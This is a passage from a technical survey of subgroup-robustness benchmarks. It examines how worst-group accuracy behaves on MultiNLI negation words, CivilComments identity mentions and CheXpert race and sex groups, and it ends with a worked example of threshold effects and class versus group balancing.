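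Joshi and colleagues define a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. They acknowledge that this makes almost every word spurious, including negation. More usefully, they attribute the correlation to both the effect of negation on meaning, which a model should learn, and the workers' habit of denying the premise, which doesn't help determine whether a particular sentence contradicts another. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced more naturally. If that is right, the habit accounts for most of the 76%, and a model that has learned to associate "no" with contradiction will make avoidable mistakes on other text.

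*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for a stricter standard, that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label, because meaning comes from the way words combine. It names "not" as a word whose strong link to the label is a problem. By this standard, a third of the pairs with a listed word should be contradictions. The paper models the bias as if writers drew sentences from unbiased language and discarded some. If that model is extended to three labels, MultiNLI's workers would have had to discard about 84% of the entailment and neutral sentences with a listed word. Collecting more data in the same way would not remove the bias.

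Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that "not" could be called a genuine sign of contradiction, and that balancing single words doesn't achieve what Gardner and colleagues want. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word is equally common under both labels, yet a model can memorise the four phrases and then misread "not very good". Balancing ever longer combinations would eventually leave nothing to learn. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

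The two sides disagree mainly about how to build datasets. Neither wants a model that decides from "no" alone or one that ignores it. Worst-group accuracy is compatible with both positions, since it measures only whether answers are correct, not how the model reaches them. "Spurious" is a reasonable description of the workers' habit, but not of negation itself.

Joshi and colleagues expect some group gap to remain even in balanced data, because pairs with a necessary word can require different skills from pairs without it, such as understanding a double negative. They tested this with another necessary feature, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Models trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, although the three labels were equally common in training. Low accuracy on neutral pairs with "never" could therefore come from the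 shortcut, from harder sentences or from both.

A model can also score better while still representing negation. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect a feature from a model's internal representation, and used it to measure how easily the feature could be extracted. Group DRO cut this measure from 47.6 to 14.7 for a meaningless "!!" that they had attached mostly to neutral pairs, but for negation the measure went from 2.6 to 2.8. Group DRO apparently taught the model to use negation differently, which is what the task requires.

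*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) turns this idea into a training method. It estimates how much a feature actually affects the label, then penalises the model if its predictions depend on the feature more or less than that. Users can also set the target effect to zero if fairness requires it, which might suit identity mentions in comments but would make no sense for negation.

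### Robustness, not fairness

The six groups in MultiNLI consist of sentence pairs, not people, so higher accuracy on a group such as "neutral with a listed word" doesn't benefit any demographic group. The gain is in robustness, meaning that the model should do better on text that doesn't follow the crowd workers' habits.

Researchers call correlations "spurious" for different reasons, which are easy to confuse because the word is the same. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined how 287 papers used the term. In 44% of them, a correlation was spurious because it would not generalise to new data, and in 28% because it was harmful, with some papers giving both reasons. Only the first applies to the negation words.

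Averaging scores over several datasets hides this difference. In Idrissi and colleagues' results for CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, group DRO has a mean worst-group accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 78.8% for a simpler method that cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On MultiNLI, the simpler method discards a lot of data to remove a shortcut found in few sentence pairs. Without that dataset, the simpler method has the higher mean, 82.2% compared with 81.3% for group DRO. Anyone who used the four-dataset mean to measure fairness would therefore prefer group DRO because of how it handles negation words such as "no" and "never".

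Inference data can also raise fairness problems. Gururangan and colleagues mention earlier work that found gender, racial, religious and age stereotypes in the hypotheses workers wrote for SNLI. Testing for these stereotypes would require grouping examples by the people the sentences describe.

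## CivilComments: toxicity and mentions of identity

In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. This brings it closer to a fairness problem than CelebA or MultiNLI, because websites use toxicity classifiers to moderate discussions. A classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity can block ordinary conversation about gay people.

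### How the comments got their labels

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset to measure this fault. Borkan and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the public toxicity classifier Perspective. One of their measures, BPSN AUC, is the probability that a random toxic comment that doesn't mention a given identity scores higher than a random harmless comment that does. On simple sentences made from templates, an early version of Perspective scored 0.43 for "homosexual", so it usually ranked the harmless sentence as more toxic. A later version, trained on extra harmless comments containing such words, scored 0.91. Template sentences are much simpler than real discussions, so Borkan and colleagues also needed labeled real comments.

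The comments come from independent English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Paid raters judged the toxicity of 1.8 million of them, choosing from "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". A toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. Koh and colleagues state that at least ten people rated each comment, whereas *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* gives the usual number as up to ten. The published data give the share of raters who found each comment toxic, and Koh and colleagues turned this share into a yes-or-no label by majority vote. A comment that four out of ten raters found toxic is therefore labelled "non-toxic", the same label as one that none of them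 found toxic.

For about 450,000 comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. The questions covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Raters can recognise a reference to gay people in "same-sex marriage", which a word search like MultiNLI's would miss. Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of these comments so that raters would often see mentions of identity. These mentions are therefore probably more common in this part of the data than in online discussion generally. Toxic comments are also more common, making up 11.3% of the benchmark's training set compared with 8.0% of the full collection.

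The WILDS version, by Koh and colleagues, uses only comments with identity annotations and reduces the list to eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Merging the rarer identities gave each of the eight at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments, but it can hide differences within a merged group. "Other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and any remaining religion. Borkan and colleagues found that mentions of Jewish people were among those that raised Perspective's scores most, yet a model could do badly on comments about Jews and still score well on the merged group.

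### Who is mentioned, not who wrote the comment

The identity annotations record which identities a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. An insult aimed at Muslims, for example, counts as a mention of Muslims whether or not the writer is Muslim. One comment that Koh and colleagues print, "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses", mentions a religion and also reveals that it is the writer's own. Another, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", mentions two identities without revealing whether the writer has either.

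Mentioning an identity is easy to confuse with disclosing one's own. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* uses the dataset to demonstrate a statistical correction, and describes the annotations as recording whether a comment discloses "aspects of personal identity". That description fits the first comment but not the second. A study that used this variable to examine people who reveal their identity online would also include people who discuss or attack others.

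High accuracy on comments that mention Black people is no evidence that a classifier treats Black commenters well. Koh and colleagues cite several studies in which language software made more errors on African-American English than on standard American English. A toxicity classifier could misclassify harmless comments in that dialect as toxic and still do well on every group in CivilComments. Testing for this would require knowing who wrote each comment. Mentions have the advantage of being available even when comments are anonymous.

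### Three versions of the groups

Papers that report results on "CivilComments" do not all use the same groups. Three versions are common:

| Version | Groups | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | 16, overlapping: each of eight identities with each label | 269,038 training and 133,782 test comments | Lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups |
| Coarse | 4, separate: any identity or none, with each label | 269,038 training comments | Lowest of four accuracies, if used for testing |
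| SubpopBench | 16: each of eight identities with each label | 148,304 training and 71,854 test rows | Lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups |

In WILDS, a comment belongs to a group for each identity it mentions. Koh and colleagues put all comments on the same article into the same split, so a model cannot benefit from having seen other parts of a test discussion during training. They chose worst-group accuracy partly for simplicity, after consulting the dataset's creators. An earlier public competition used a weighted combination of several measures, including the AUROC among comments that mention a given identity. That AUROC can be misleading because it assumes the classifier can use a separate threshold for each identity. If a model raised the scores of all comments that mention Muslims equally, their AUROC would stay the same, but a shared threshold would flag more of the harmless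 ones.

A comment that mentions none of the eight identities isn't in any WILDS group. Judging by the coarse counts, such comments make up 60% of the training comments and 42% of the toxic ones. The earlier argument that worst-group accuracy is a lower limit for any mixture of groups therefore doesn't apply to ordinary comment sections. A model could miss most toxic comments that mention none of these identities and still have high worst-group accuracy.

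The coarse version avoids this problem because its four groups cover every comment exactly once. Idrissi and colleagues, who use this version to train group DRO, count 90,337 non-toxic and 17,784 toxic comments that mention an identity, and 148,186 non-toxic and 12,731 toxic comments that mention none. Comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic (16.4% compared with 7.9%). But all identities share one group, so good results on comments about Christians can offset bad results on comments about Black people.

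Yang and colleagues state that SubpopBench uses the standard WILDS splits, but its 148,304 training rows match neither the 269,038 training comments in WILDS nor the 108,121 of those that mention an identity. The 16 group sizes in the WILDS test set, however, add up to 71,854, exactly the number of test rows in SubpopBench. SubpopBench therefore almost certainly repeats each comment once for every identity it mentions and leaves out comments that mention none. If so, a training comment that mentions an identity appears 1.37 times on average.

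For any given model, this repetition changes average accuracy but not worst-group accuracy on the test set, because each of the 16 groups contains the same comments as in WILDS. A model that labels every comment non-toxic would have an average accuracy of 82% on SubpopBench's rows but about 89% on WILDS. Group gaps from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

### One comment, several groups

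The comment about bicycle licensing, labeled "non-toxic", can serve as an example for each version. Suppose the test set contains a similar comment and a model wrongly classifies it as toxic.

In WILDS, a mistake on a non-toxic comment that mentions both Black and LGBTQ people counts in both of those non-toxic groups. Each group has a little over 3,000 test comments, so each group's accuracy falls by about 0.03 percentage points. The average accuracy counts the mistake once. The coarse version counts it as one error among all non-toxic comments that mention an identity, regardless of which identity. In SubpopBench, the comment fills two rows with the same text and label, so the average counts the mistake twice. If the comment were in the training set, ordinary training would also give it twice the weight of a comment that mentions one identity.

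Koh and colleagues also tried training with 512 groups, one for each label and each possible combination of the eight identities. A non-toxic comment that mentions Black and LGBTQ people, and none of the other six identities, then belongs to only one group. The groups no longer overlap, but many contain too few comments to estimate a model's accuracy on them. A model may do especially badly on comments that mention several identities, but the dataset is too small to show whether it does.

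Papers from 2026 add further variation. Wang and colleagues use what they call "the standard 16 identity-label groups", but they copy competing methods' scores from papers that each followed their own protocol. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combine the predictions of eight language models and report accuracy on the worst demographic group. In describing the experiment, they name groups such as Christian, Muslim and LGBTQ but don't mention splitting them by label.

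The meaning of the reported worst-group accuracy of 59.7% depends on whether the groups are split by label. If they are not, a program that called every comment non-toxic would do better, because 68% of the test comments mentioning Black people are non-toxic and the share is higher for every other identity. The same program would score zero if the groups are split by label, because it would misclassify every toxic comment.

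Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use a single attribute, Black or White, so the bicycle comment belongs with non-toxic comments about Black people, and its mention of LGBTQ people doesn't affect its group. They also deliberately change one group, so that none of the toxic comments in the Black group mention White people in training, but all of them do in the test set. Their worst-group score therefore also measures how well a model handles a change within a group, which the usual version doesn't test.

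### Harmless comments removed, toxic comments missed

A toxicity classifier that flags harmless comments about an identity makes it harder for people to discuss that identity, including people who share it. If it misses toxic comments, their targets are left exposed to abuse. Worst-group accuracy gives both errors the same weight, but Koh and colleagues note that a website might reasonably weigh them differently.

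In the original experiment, a language model trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. It did worse on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. Its accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions, the smallest of the 16 groups. The worst-group accuracy is lower than this probably because it averages the lowest group accuracy from each of five training runs, and the group with the lowest accuracy can differ between runs.

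Koh and colleagues give a full breakdown for a model trained to do equally well on the two labels, without using identities. The table combines it with the share of test comments that are toxic for each identity:

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
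| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The model flags a larger share of harmless comments about identities for which comments are more often toxic. The only exception is a one-point difference between "male" and "other religions". This pattern would fit a model that had learned how often each identity appears in toxic comments, much as a hair-colour model learns that blond men are rare. It could also arise if harmless comments about race are harder to tell from toxic ones, for example because they more often quote or discuss abuse.

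Disadvantage alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because accuracy is also low for "White". Some comments mention both Black and White people, which would make the two results more similar. Mentions of either race may also be a sign that a comment is about racial conflict.

Changing a single threshold can only trade one type of error for the other. With a higher threshold, the model would flag fewer harmless comments about Black people but miss more toxic comments about Christians, which already have the lowest accuracy in the table. To reduce both errors, the model would need scores that separate toxic from harmless comments better or depend less on the identity mentioned.

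A model also should not ignore identities altogether. As with negation in MultiNLI, an identity term can help determine the label, since an attack on people for being Muslim is toxic partly because of whom it attacks. CivilComments has separate annotations for identity attacks, and Koh and colleagues suggest that training on them could help a model distinguish an attack from a mere mention.

### Disagreement among raters

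A majority vote gives every comment a definite label, even when the raters were nearly evenly split. If 40% of all possible raters would find a comment toxic, ten raters chosen at random would still produce a toxic majority about 17% of the time. As with CelebA's mislabelled photographs, such errors matter most in small groups. If 2% of the harmless test comments mentioning other religions were mislabelled as toxic this way, they would make up about 60 of the 520 comments in the corresponding toxic group. A model that judged those 60 comments correctly would lose more than 11 points of accuracy on that group.

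Koh and colleagues also mention that raters may disagree more on comments about some identities than others, which may partly explain the group gap, but they did not measure this. They also could not measure how well a model does when trained on one identity alone, because the groups are too small. For example, comments mentioning Black people make up less than 4% of the training data. Nobody can therefore tell from their results how much of the gap a better training method could close.

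The choice of raters can matter as well as their number. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) trained separate toxicity models on ratings from LGBTQ raters, African-American raters and a control pool. The control model had comparatively low BPSN scores for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", so it often scored harmless comments containing these words above toxic comments without them. CivilComments labels also depend on who rated the comments. A model with high worst-group accuracy matches the majority judgment of the raters, but members of the group mentioned may have judged the comments differently.

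### What a toxicity score means for each identity

Websites often use a classifier's score directly, for example by sending uncertain cases to human moderators. This works best if the score is calibrated, so that about 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. A model can be calibrated over all comments but not over those that mention a particular identity. On the real comments, Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective tended to give harmless comments higher scores when they discussed an identity, especially one that people often attack online. The newer version reduced this bias in short comments but changed it little across comments of all lengths.

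Koh and colleagues suspect that standard models are poorly calibrated on minority groups, because earlier work found that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can widen the differences between groups. If a model is confidently wrong about harmless comments that mention Black people, it won't abstain and pass them to a moderator.

Equal error rates would not make a flag equally reliable for every identity. In the breakdown above, the model flags 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people and only 7% of those that mention Christians. Yet about 43% of the flagged comments that mention Black people are harmless, compared with 51% of the flagged comments that mention Christians. So few comments that mention Christians are toxic that even a 7% false positive rate produces about as many wrong flags as right ones.

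Newer language models still need calibration checks. Cetinkaya and colleagues warn that their way of extracting probabilities from such models yields overconfident estimates. A moderator who reviews only the uncertain comments needs calibrated probabilities, even though the mathematical guarantees for their method hold without them.

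## CheXpert: chest X-rays by race and sex

In CheXpert, each example is a patient's X-ray, and the attributes are the patient's race and sex. It is the closest of the four datasets to a real fairness problem, because a model that misses illness more often in one demographic group could delay treatment for those patients. But race and sex are almost unrelated to the label, so using them as a shortcut would do little to improve a model's accuracy, and low accuracy on the worst group needs another explanation.

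### Labels from radiologists' reports

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released CheXpert in 2019. It contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford's hospital between October 2002 and July 2017. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program to extract labels from the radiologist's existing report on each examination. The program looks for twelve findings, such as pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and for support devices such as pacemakers.

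The program follows fixed rules. It first finds mentions of each finding in the report, then classifies them as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "no pneumothorax" is negative and "possible pneumonia" is uncertain. It then combines the mentions into one label per finding, and leaves the label blank if the report doesn't mention the finding. All images from one examination get the same labels.

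A fourteenth label, "No Finding", applies if none of the twelve findings is positive or uncertain. Support devices don't count, so an X-ray that shows a pacemaker can still be labeled "No Finding". Yang and colleagues take the label to mean that the patient has no illness, which is too strong. The patient may have an illness that a chest X-ray can't show, or the radiologist may have missed something or left an already known condition out of the report.

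Radiologists labelled the official validation and test sets from the images, but these sets are small. The training file has 223,414 rows, according to *ShortKIT-ML Benchmark Data*, a collection for testing methods that detect shortcuts. That leaves only 902 images for the other two sets, far too few to compare a dozen groups. Researchers who study race and sex therefore usually split the training file to make their own test sets, so their test labels come from the program.

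The original CheXpert files list each patient's sex and age but not race. Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data* later added self-reported race, after researchers found that models can easily predict race from the X-rays. A newer version, CheXpert Plus, also includes each patient's race and insurance. Self-reported race is better evidence of identity than a label assigned from appearance, such as CelebA's "male".

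### Twelve groups and a random split

In SubpopBench, the model has to predict "No Finding". Yang and colleagues split the images by race (White, Black or Other), sex (male or female) and label, which gives 12 groups. The largest has 51,606 of the 167,093 training images and the smallest has 506. Judging by these sizes, the largest group is White men with a finding, and the smallest is either Black men or Black women without one.

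SubpopBench groups Asian patients under "Other" with everyone else who is neither White nor Black, so a model could do badly on Asian patients without this showing in the score. The CheXpert test set in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) has 1,082 Asian patients, compared with 515 Black patients.

Yang and colleagues' description of the CheXpert split doesn't match their image counts. They say they processed CheXpert the same way as MIMIC-CXR, a similar dataset from a Boston hospital, which they split randomly into 85% training, 5% validation and 10% test data. But CheXpert's three parts have 167,093, 22,280 and 33,419 images, or 75%, 10% and 15%.

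They don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same part of the split, and the counts suggest that they didn't. Each part is within one image of its exact share of the 222,792 images. Since some patients have many more X-rays than others, a split by patient would probably have been off by hundreds of images. With a split by image, if one of a patient's four X-rays is in the test set, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. Some of those come from the same examination and so have the same label. Scores on this test set are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be for new patients.

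A random split also gives the training and test data the same distribution, unlike in Waterbirds, so any correlation that helps in training helps equally in testing. Worst-group accuracy then measures how well a model does on a small part of the same hospital's patients. The smallest group should have only about 100 test images.

### Different tests under one name

Papers that report results on CheXpert may test different labels and patient groups. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, train models for four labels and compare eight demographic groups defined by sex, age (split at 60) and whether the patient is White. Lotfinia and colleagues use every label except "No Finding" and compare patients by one attribute at a time.

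| Source | Labels predicted | Demographic groups | Test images | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | "No Finding" | 6, by race and sex | 33,419 | Worst-group accuracy, with each group split by label |
| Sun and colleagues | "No Finding" and three findings | 8, by sex, age and White or non-White | 34,809 | Differences between groups in equalised odds and AUROC |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | Twelve findings and support devices | By race, sex, age or insurance | 29,318 | Differences between groups in AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate |

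Like the groups, the measures are not comparable. The equalised-odds gap was 15.4% with ERM, 12.4% with group DRO and 10.9% with Sun and colleagues' method. Such gaps can also shrink because predictions get worse for better-off groups. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two labels, fell from 76.4% with ERM to 75.5% with Sun and colleagues' method and 75.0% with group DRO, so at least some patients must have received worse predictions. These averages don't show whether predictions improved for the worst-off patients.

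### What the SubpopBench gap consists of

A model that Yang and colleagues trained with ERM has an average accuracy of 86.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 50.2%. Most of this gap of almost 37 points is unrelated to race or sex, even though the groups are defined by both.

The model's balanced accuracy is 72.8%, and about 10% of the images have the label "No Finding". Together with the average accuracy, these figures imply that the model is right on about 55% of X-rays without a finding and 90% of those with one. The worst group is thus about 5 points below the average for patients without a finding across all races and sexes. The other 32 points of the gap are the difference between that average and the average for all patients.

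Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy to 74.5%. By the same calculation, however, accuracy on X-rays with a finding falls from about 90% to 79%, so the model calls about twice as many ill patients healthy as ERM does. Its "No Finding" predictions are correct only 28% of the time, compared with 38% for ERM. Despite its higher worst-group accuracy, the Group DRO model would therefore be worse for deciding which patients can go home.

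### The underdiagnosis debate

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined classifiers on three large chest X-ray datasets and a fourth that combined several sources. They found that the classifiers consistently underdiagnosed under-served patients, labelling them healthy when they were ill. As Lotfinia and colleagues summarise the results, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

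When "No Finding" is the positive label, the underdiagnosis rate is the false positive rate, since a false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. Overdiagnosis, or calling a healthy patient ill, is then a false negative. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) measures both errors for a newer kind of model on MIMIC-CXR. Underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Demographic groups with higher underdiagnosis rates had lower overdiagnosis rates. A model that was simply worse at reading one group's X-rays would tend to make more errors of both kinds for that group.

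Critics doubt that the differences in underdiagnosis come from the models alone. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Bernhardt and colleagues, who argue that differences in disease prevalence and label quality between groups complicate the study of underdiagnosis. Suppose the labelling program finds every real case of a disease but, in both of two groups, also wrongly assigns it to 2% of the patients who don't have it. About 7% of the positive labels would be wrong in a group where 20% of patients have the disease, compared with about 28% in a group where 5% have it. A perfect model would disagree with the wrong labels, so it would seem to miss 7% of cases in the first group and 28% in the second.

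Radiologists' errors could have the opposite effect. If they overlook a disease more often in one group, more of that group's ill patients will be labeled "No Finding". A model that misses the same cases is then scored as correct, so the measured rate of underdiagnosis will be too low for that group. Label errors therefore make the size of the reported differences uncertain, but the true differences could be larger or smaller.

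Another objection is that the race groups in the test set may differ in other ways. If one group is older and older patients are harder to diagnose, part of the race difference is really an age difference. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to account for race imbalance, age and disease prevalence, and some of the differences in error rates became smaller. *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample*, a data card from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar resampling analysis, which was repeated with one scan per patient. However, resampling doesn't add new patients, so estimates for a small group remain as uncertain as before.

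Researchers should compare patients of the same age to test whether a model treats them differently because of race, but should leave the ages as they are to find which patients the model fails most often. A missed illness does the same harm whether race or age explains the error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' finding can therefore be right about which patients the model fails most often, even if adjusting for age weakens the evidence that race is the cause.

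Glocker and colleagues also found that a model could distinguish images with and without a disease about equally well in each race group but have different error rates across the groups at a shared threshold. They tested only one type of network on two labels, so the result may or may not hold for others.

### Ranking and error rates in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They used nine public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, without changing them. For each encoder and each of 13 labels, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, which gave 117 models. They gave each model one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data.

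They then compared race groups within each hospital. For each model, they took the difference between the highest and lowest group and resampled the patients 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They kept each patient's images together when resampling, because images of one person are not independent. When they shuffled race at random among patients and treated every image as independent, about half of the tests for a difference in false positive rate were significant, though no real difference existed.

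In these tests, a positive label means that a disease or device is present, so a false positive is a false alarm, not a missed illness. Sensitivity is the true positive rate.

| Race differences within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
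| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUROC (expected by chance) | 6.0 points (4.6) | 3.4 points (3.3) |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

The result was stronger in Boston than at Stanford, where fewer than half of the models had a significant difference in false positive rate and the typical difference was half as large. The results by sex were similar. No sex difference in AUROC was significant at either hospital, but the difference in false positive rate was significant for 93 models in Boston and 55 at Stanford.

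When patients from all the hospitals were combined, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but this result is misleading because a difference between the hospitals looked like a difference between races. Three quarters of the Black patients and all the Hispanic patients came from Boston, while three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford.

Lotfinia and colleagues infer that the race groups differ mainly in where their scores lie relative to the shared threshold. If a model gives one group higher scores overall, that group will have more false alarms but fewer missed cases, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group. In 107 of the Boston models, race groups with a higher false positive rate tended to have higher sensitivity. In 60 models, the same race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity, about twice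 the 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a developer who finds a race difference could examine the threshold for each group before retraining the model.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker at Stanford, where the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 48 models, compared with 39 expected. Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. More missed cases among Black patients would be consistent with the underdiagnosis finding, but none of the differences in sensitivity was statistically significant.

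Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant differences in AUROC doesn't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. At Stanford, a typical model's race difference had to exceed about 6.5 points to be significant, even before correcting for testing many models. The researchers also added noise to the scores of one randomly composed group to check how often the test detects a real difference. When the noise produced a typical AUROC difference of 4.2 points, the test detected it only a quarter of the time. The test could easily have missed a race difference of a few points, which is large enough to matter to patients.

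They also didn't test whether separate thresholds would remove the differences in error rates. Sun and colleagues report a discouraging result for FairREAD, a method that Lotfinia and colleagues describe as using separate thresholds for each group. Its equalised-odds gap was 19.4%, wider than the 15.4% for ERM. But FairREAD also feeds demographic information into the model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds.

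Changing the encoder made little difference. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models, most of them on encoders they had trained themselves. The median race difference in false positive rate within hospitals was 8.9 points with encoders trained on the natural mix of patients, 9.6 with encoders trained on equal numbers from each race category, and 9.3 with an encoder with random weights. Balancing the encoder's training data by race therefore didn't help. But the classifiers on top of the encoders all learned from the natural mix, so balancing the groups at that later stage, where many SubpopBench methods intervene, could still help.

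For age, however, AUROC differed significantly between groups within hospitals for 64 of the 117 models. These models were worse at ranking patients of some ages, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. AUROC also differed by insurance at first, but none of these differences remained significant when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band. SubpopBench does not group patients by age, so its worst-group accuracy cannot show the clearest difference in ranking that these models have.

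### Why race is not spurious in the way a background is

In Waterbirds, a model can ignore the background without losing any information it needs to recognise the bird. Race and sex in CheXpert barely correlate with the label, and this is only one of the ways they differ from the background in Waterbirds.

Patients of different races also differ in other ways, which may include their age, illnesses, access to care and the way the hospital takes their X-rays. Some of these differences bear on the diagnosis. In CXRMultisite, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the hospital is a closer equivalent of the Waterbirds background. They selected the images so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from Boston and 90% of the healthy patients from Stanford. A model could then predict pneumonia from the look of a hospital's images, although being at a particular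 hospital is not a sign that a patient has the disease.

A model can detect race without its diagnosis depending on it. Sun and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict sex and ethnicity from the features that their models used for diagnosis. With ERM, these classifiers were correct 86.2% of the time for sex and 62.0% for ethnicity. With Sun and colleagues' own method, the figures were still 82.5% and 59.4%, although the equalised-odds gap had shrunk by almost a third. Most of the demographic information remained, so its presence alone cannot explain the size of the gap.

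Making a model ignore the background fixes its reliance on the background, but making it ignore race may not close the gap between race groups. A model that ignored race completely could still miss more illness in one group, for example because that group's disease was at an earlier stage and harder to see. Those patients would have as much reason to complain as if the model had used their race.

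## How imbalance produces gaps and gains

Any dataset with a rare label can produce a gap like the one in CheXpert, even if the model recognises that label equally well in every group.

### A gap from the threshold alone

Most classifiers compute a score for each example and predict the positive label if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negative examples and on 2 for positive ones. Suppose also that a share $p$ = 15% of the examples are positive, about the share of blond people in CelebA. Average accuracy is highest when the threshold sits at the score where positive and negative examples are equally common:

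$$t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.87$$

With this threshold, the model labels 55% of the positives and 97% of the negatives correctly, for an average accuracy of 91%. With a threshold of 1, it labels 84% of each correctly, so average accuracy falls to 84%. Worst-group accuracy rises by 29 points and the group gap disappears, even though the model and its scores are unchanged. The AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, is therefore 92% in both cases.

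Among 1,000 examples, the lower threshold avoids 43 missed positives and adds 109 false alarms. The change raises worst-group accuracy, but it does more good than harm only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

ERM tends towards the higher threshold because it minimises the average loss. Class balancing, which makes every label count equally in training, sets $p$ to one half, so the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1. A developer could get the same result by changing only the threshold after training.

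### A gap from using base rates

Now suppose the model can also tell from the face whether the person is a man or a woman, and that 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond, as in CelebA's training images. Suppose too that hair color is equally easy to judge for both. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.57 for women and 2.94 for men. A neural network with a single threshold can produce the same effect by lowering the score of any face that looks male.

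The model now correctly identifies 67% of blond women but only 17% of blond men, although the AUROC within each sex is still 92%. Using perceived sex raises average accuracy from 91% to 92%, so ERM favors a model that uses it.

The two kinds of balancing have different effects on this model:

| Training data | Blond women | Blond men | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
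| As collected | 67% | 17% | 94% | 99.8% | 92% |
| Class-balanced | 90% | 47% | 76% | 98% | 87% |
| Group-balanced | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Class balancing raises worst-group accuracy from 17% to 47%, but the model relies on perceived sex as much as before. Both thresholds fall by 0.87 and stay 1.37 apart. The gap between women and men in true positive rate narrows only from about 50 points to 43, and the gap in true negative rate widens from 6 points to 22. Someone judging by equalised odds could reasonably call this model less fair than the original. Group balancing makes blond hair equally common among men and women, so sex no longer helps predict hair colour.

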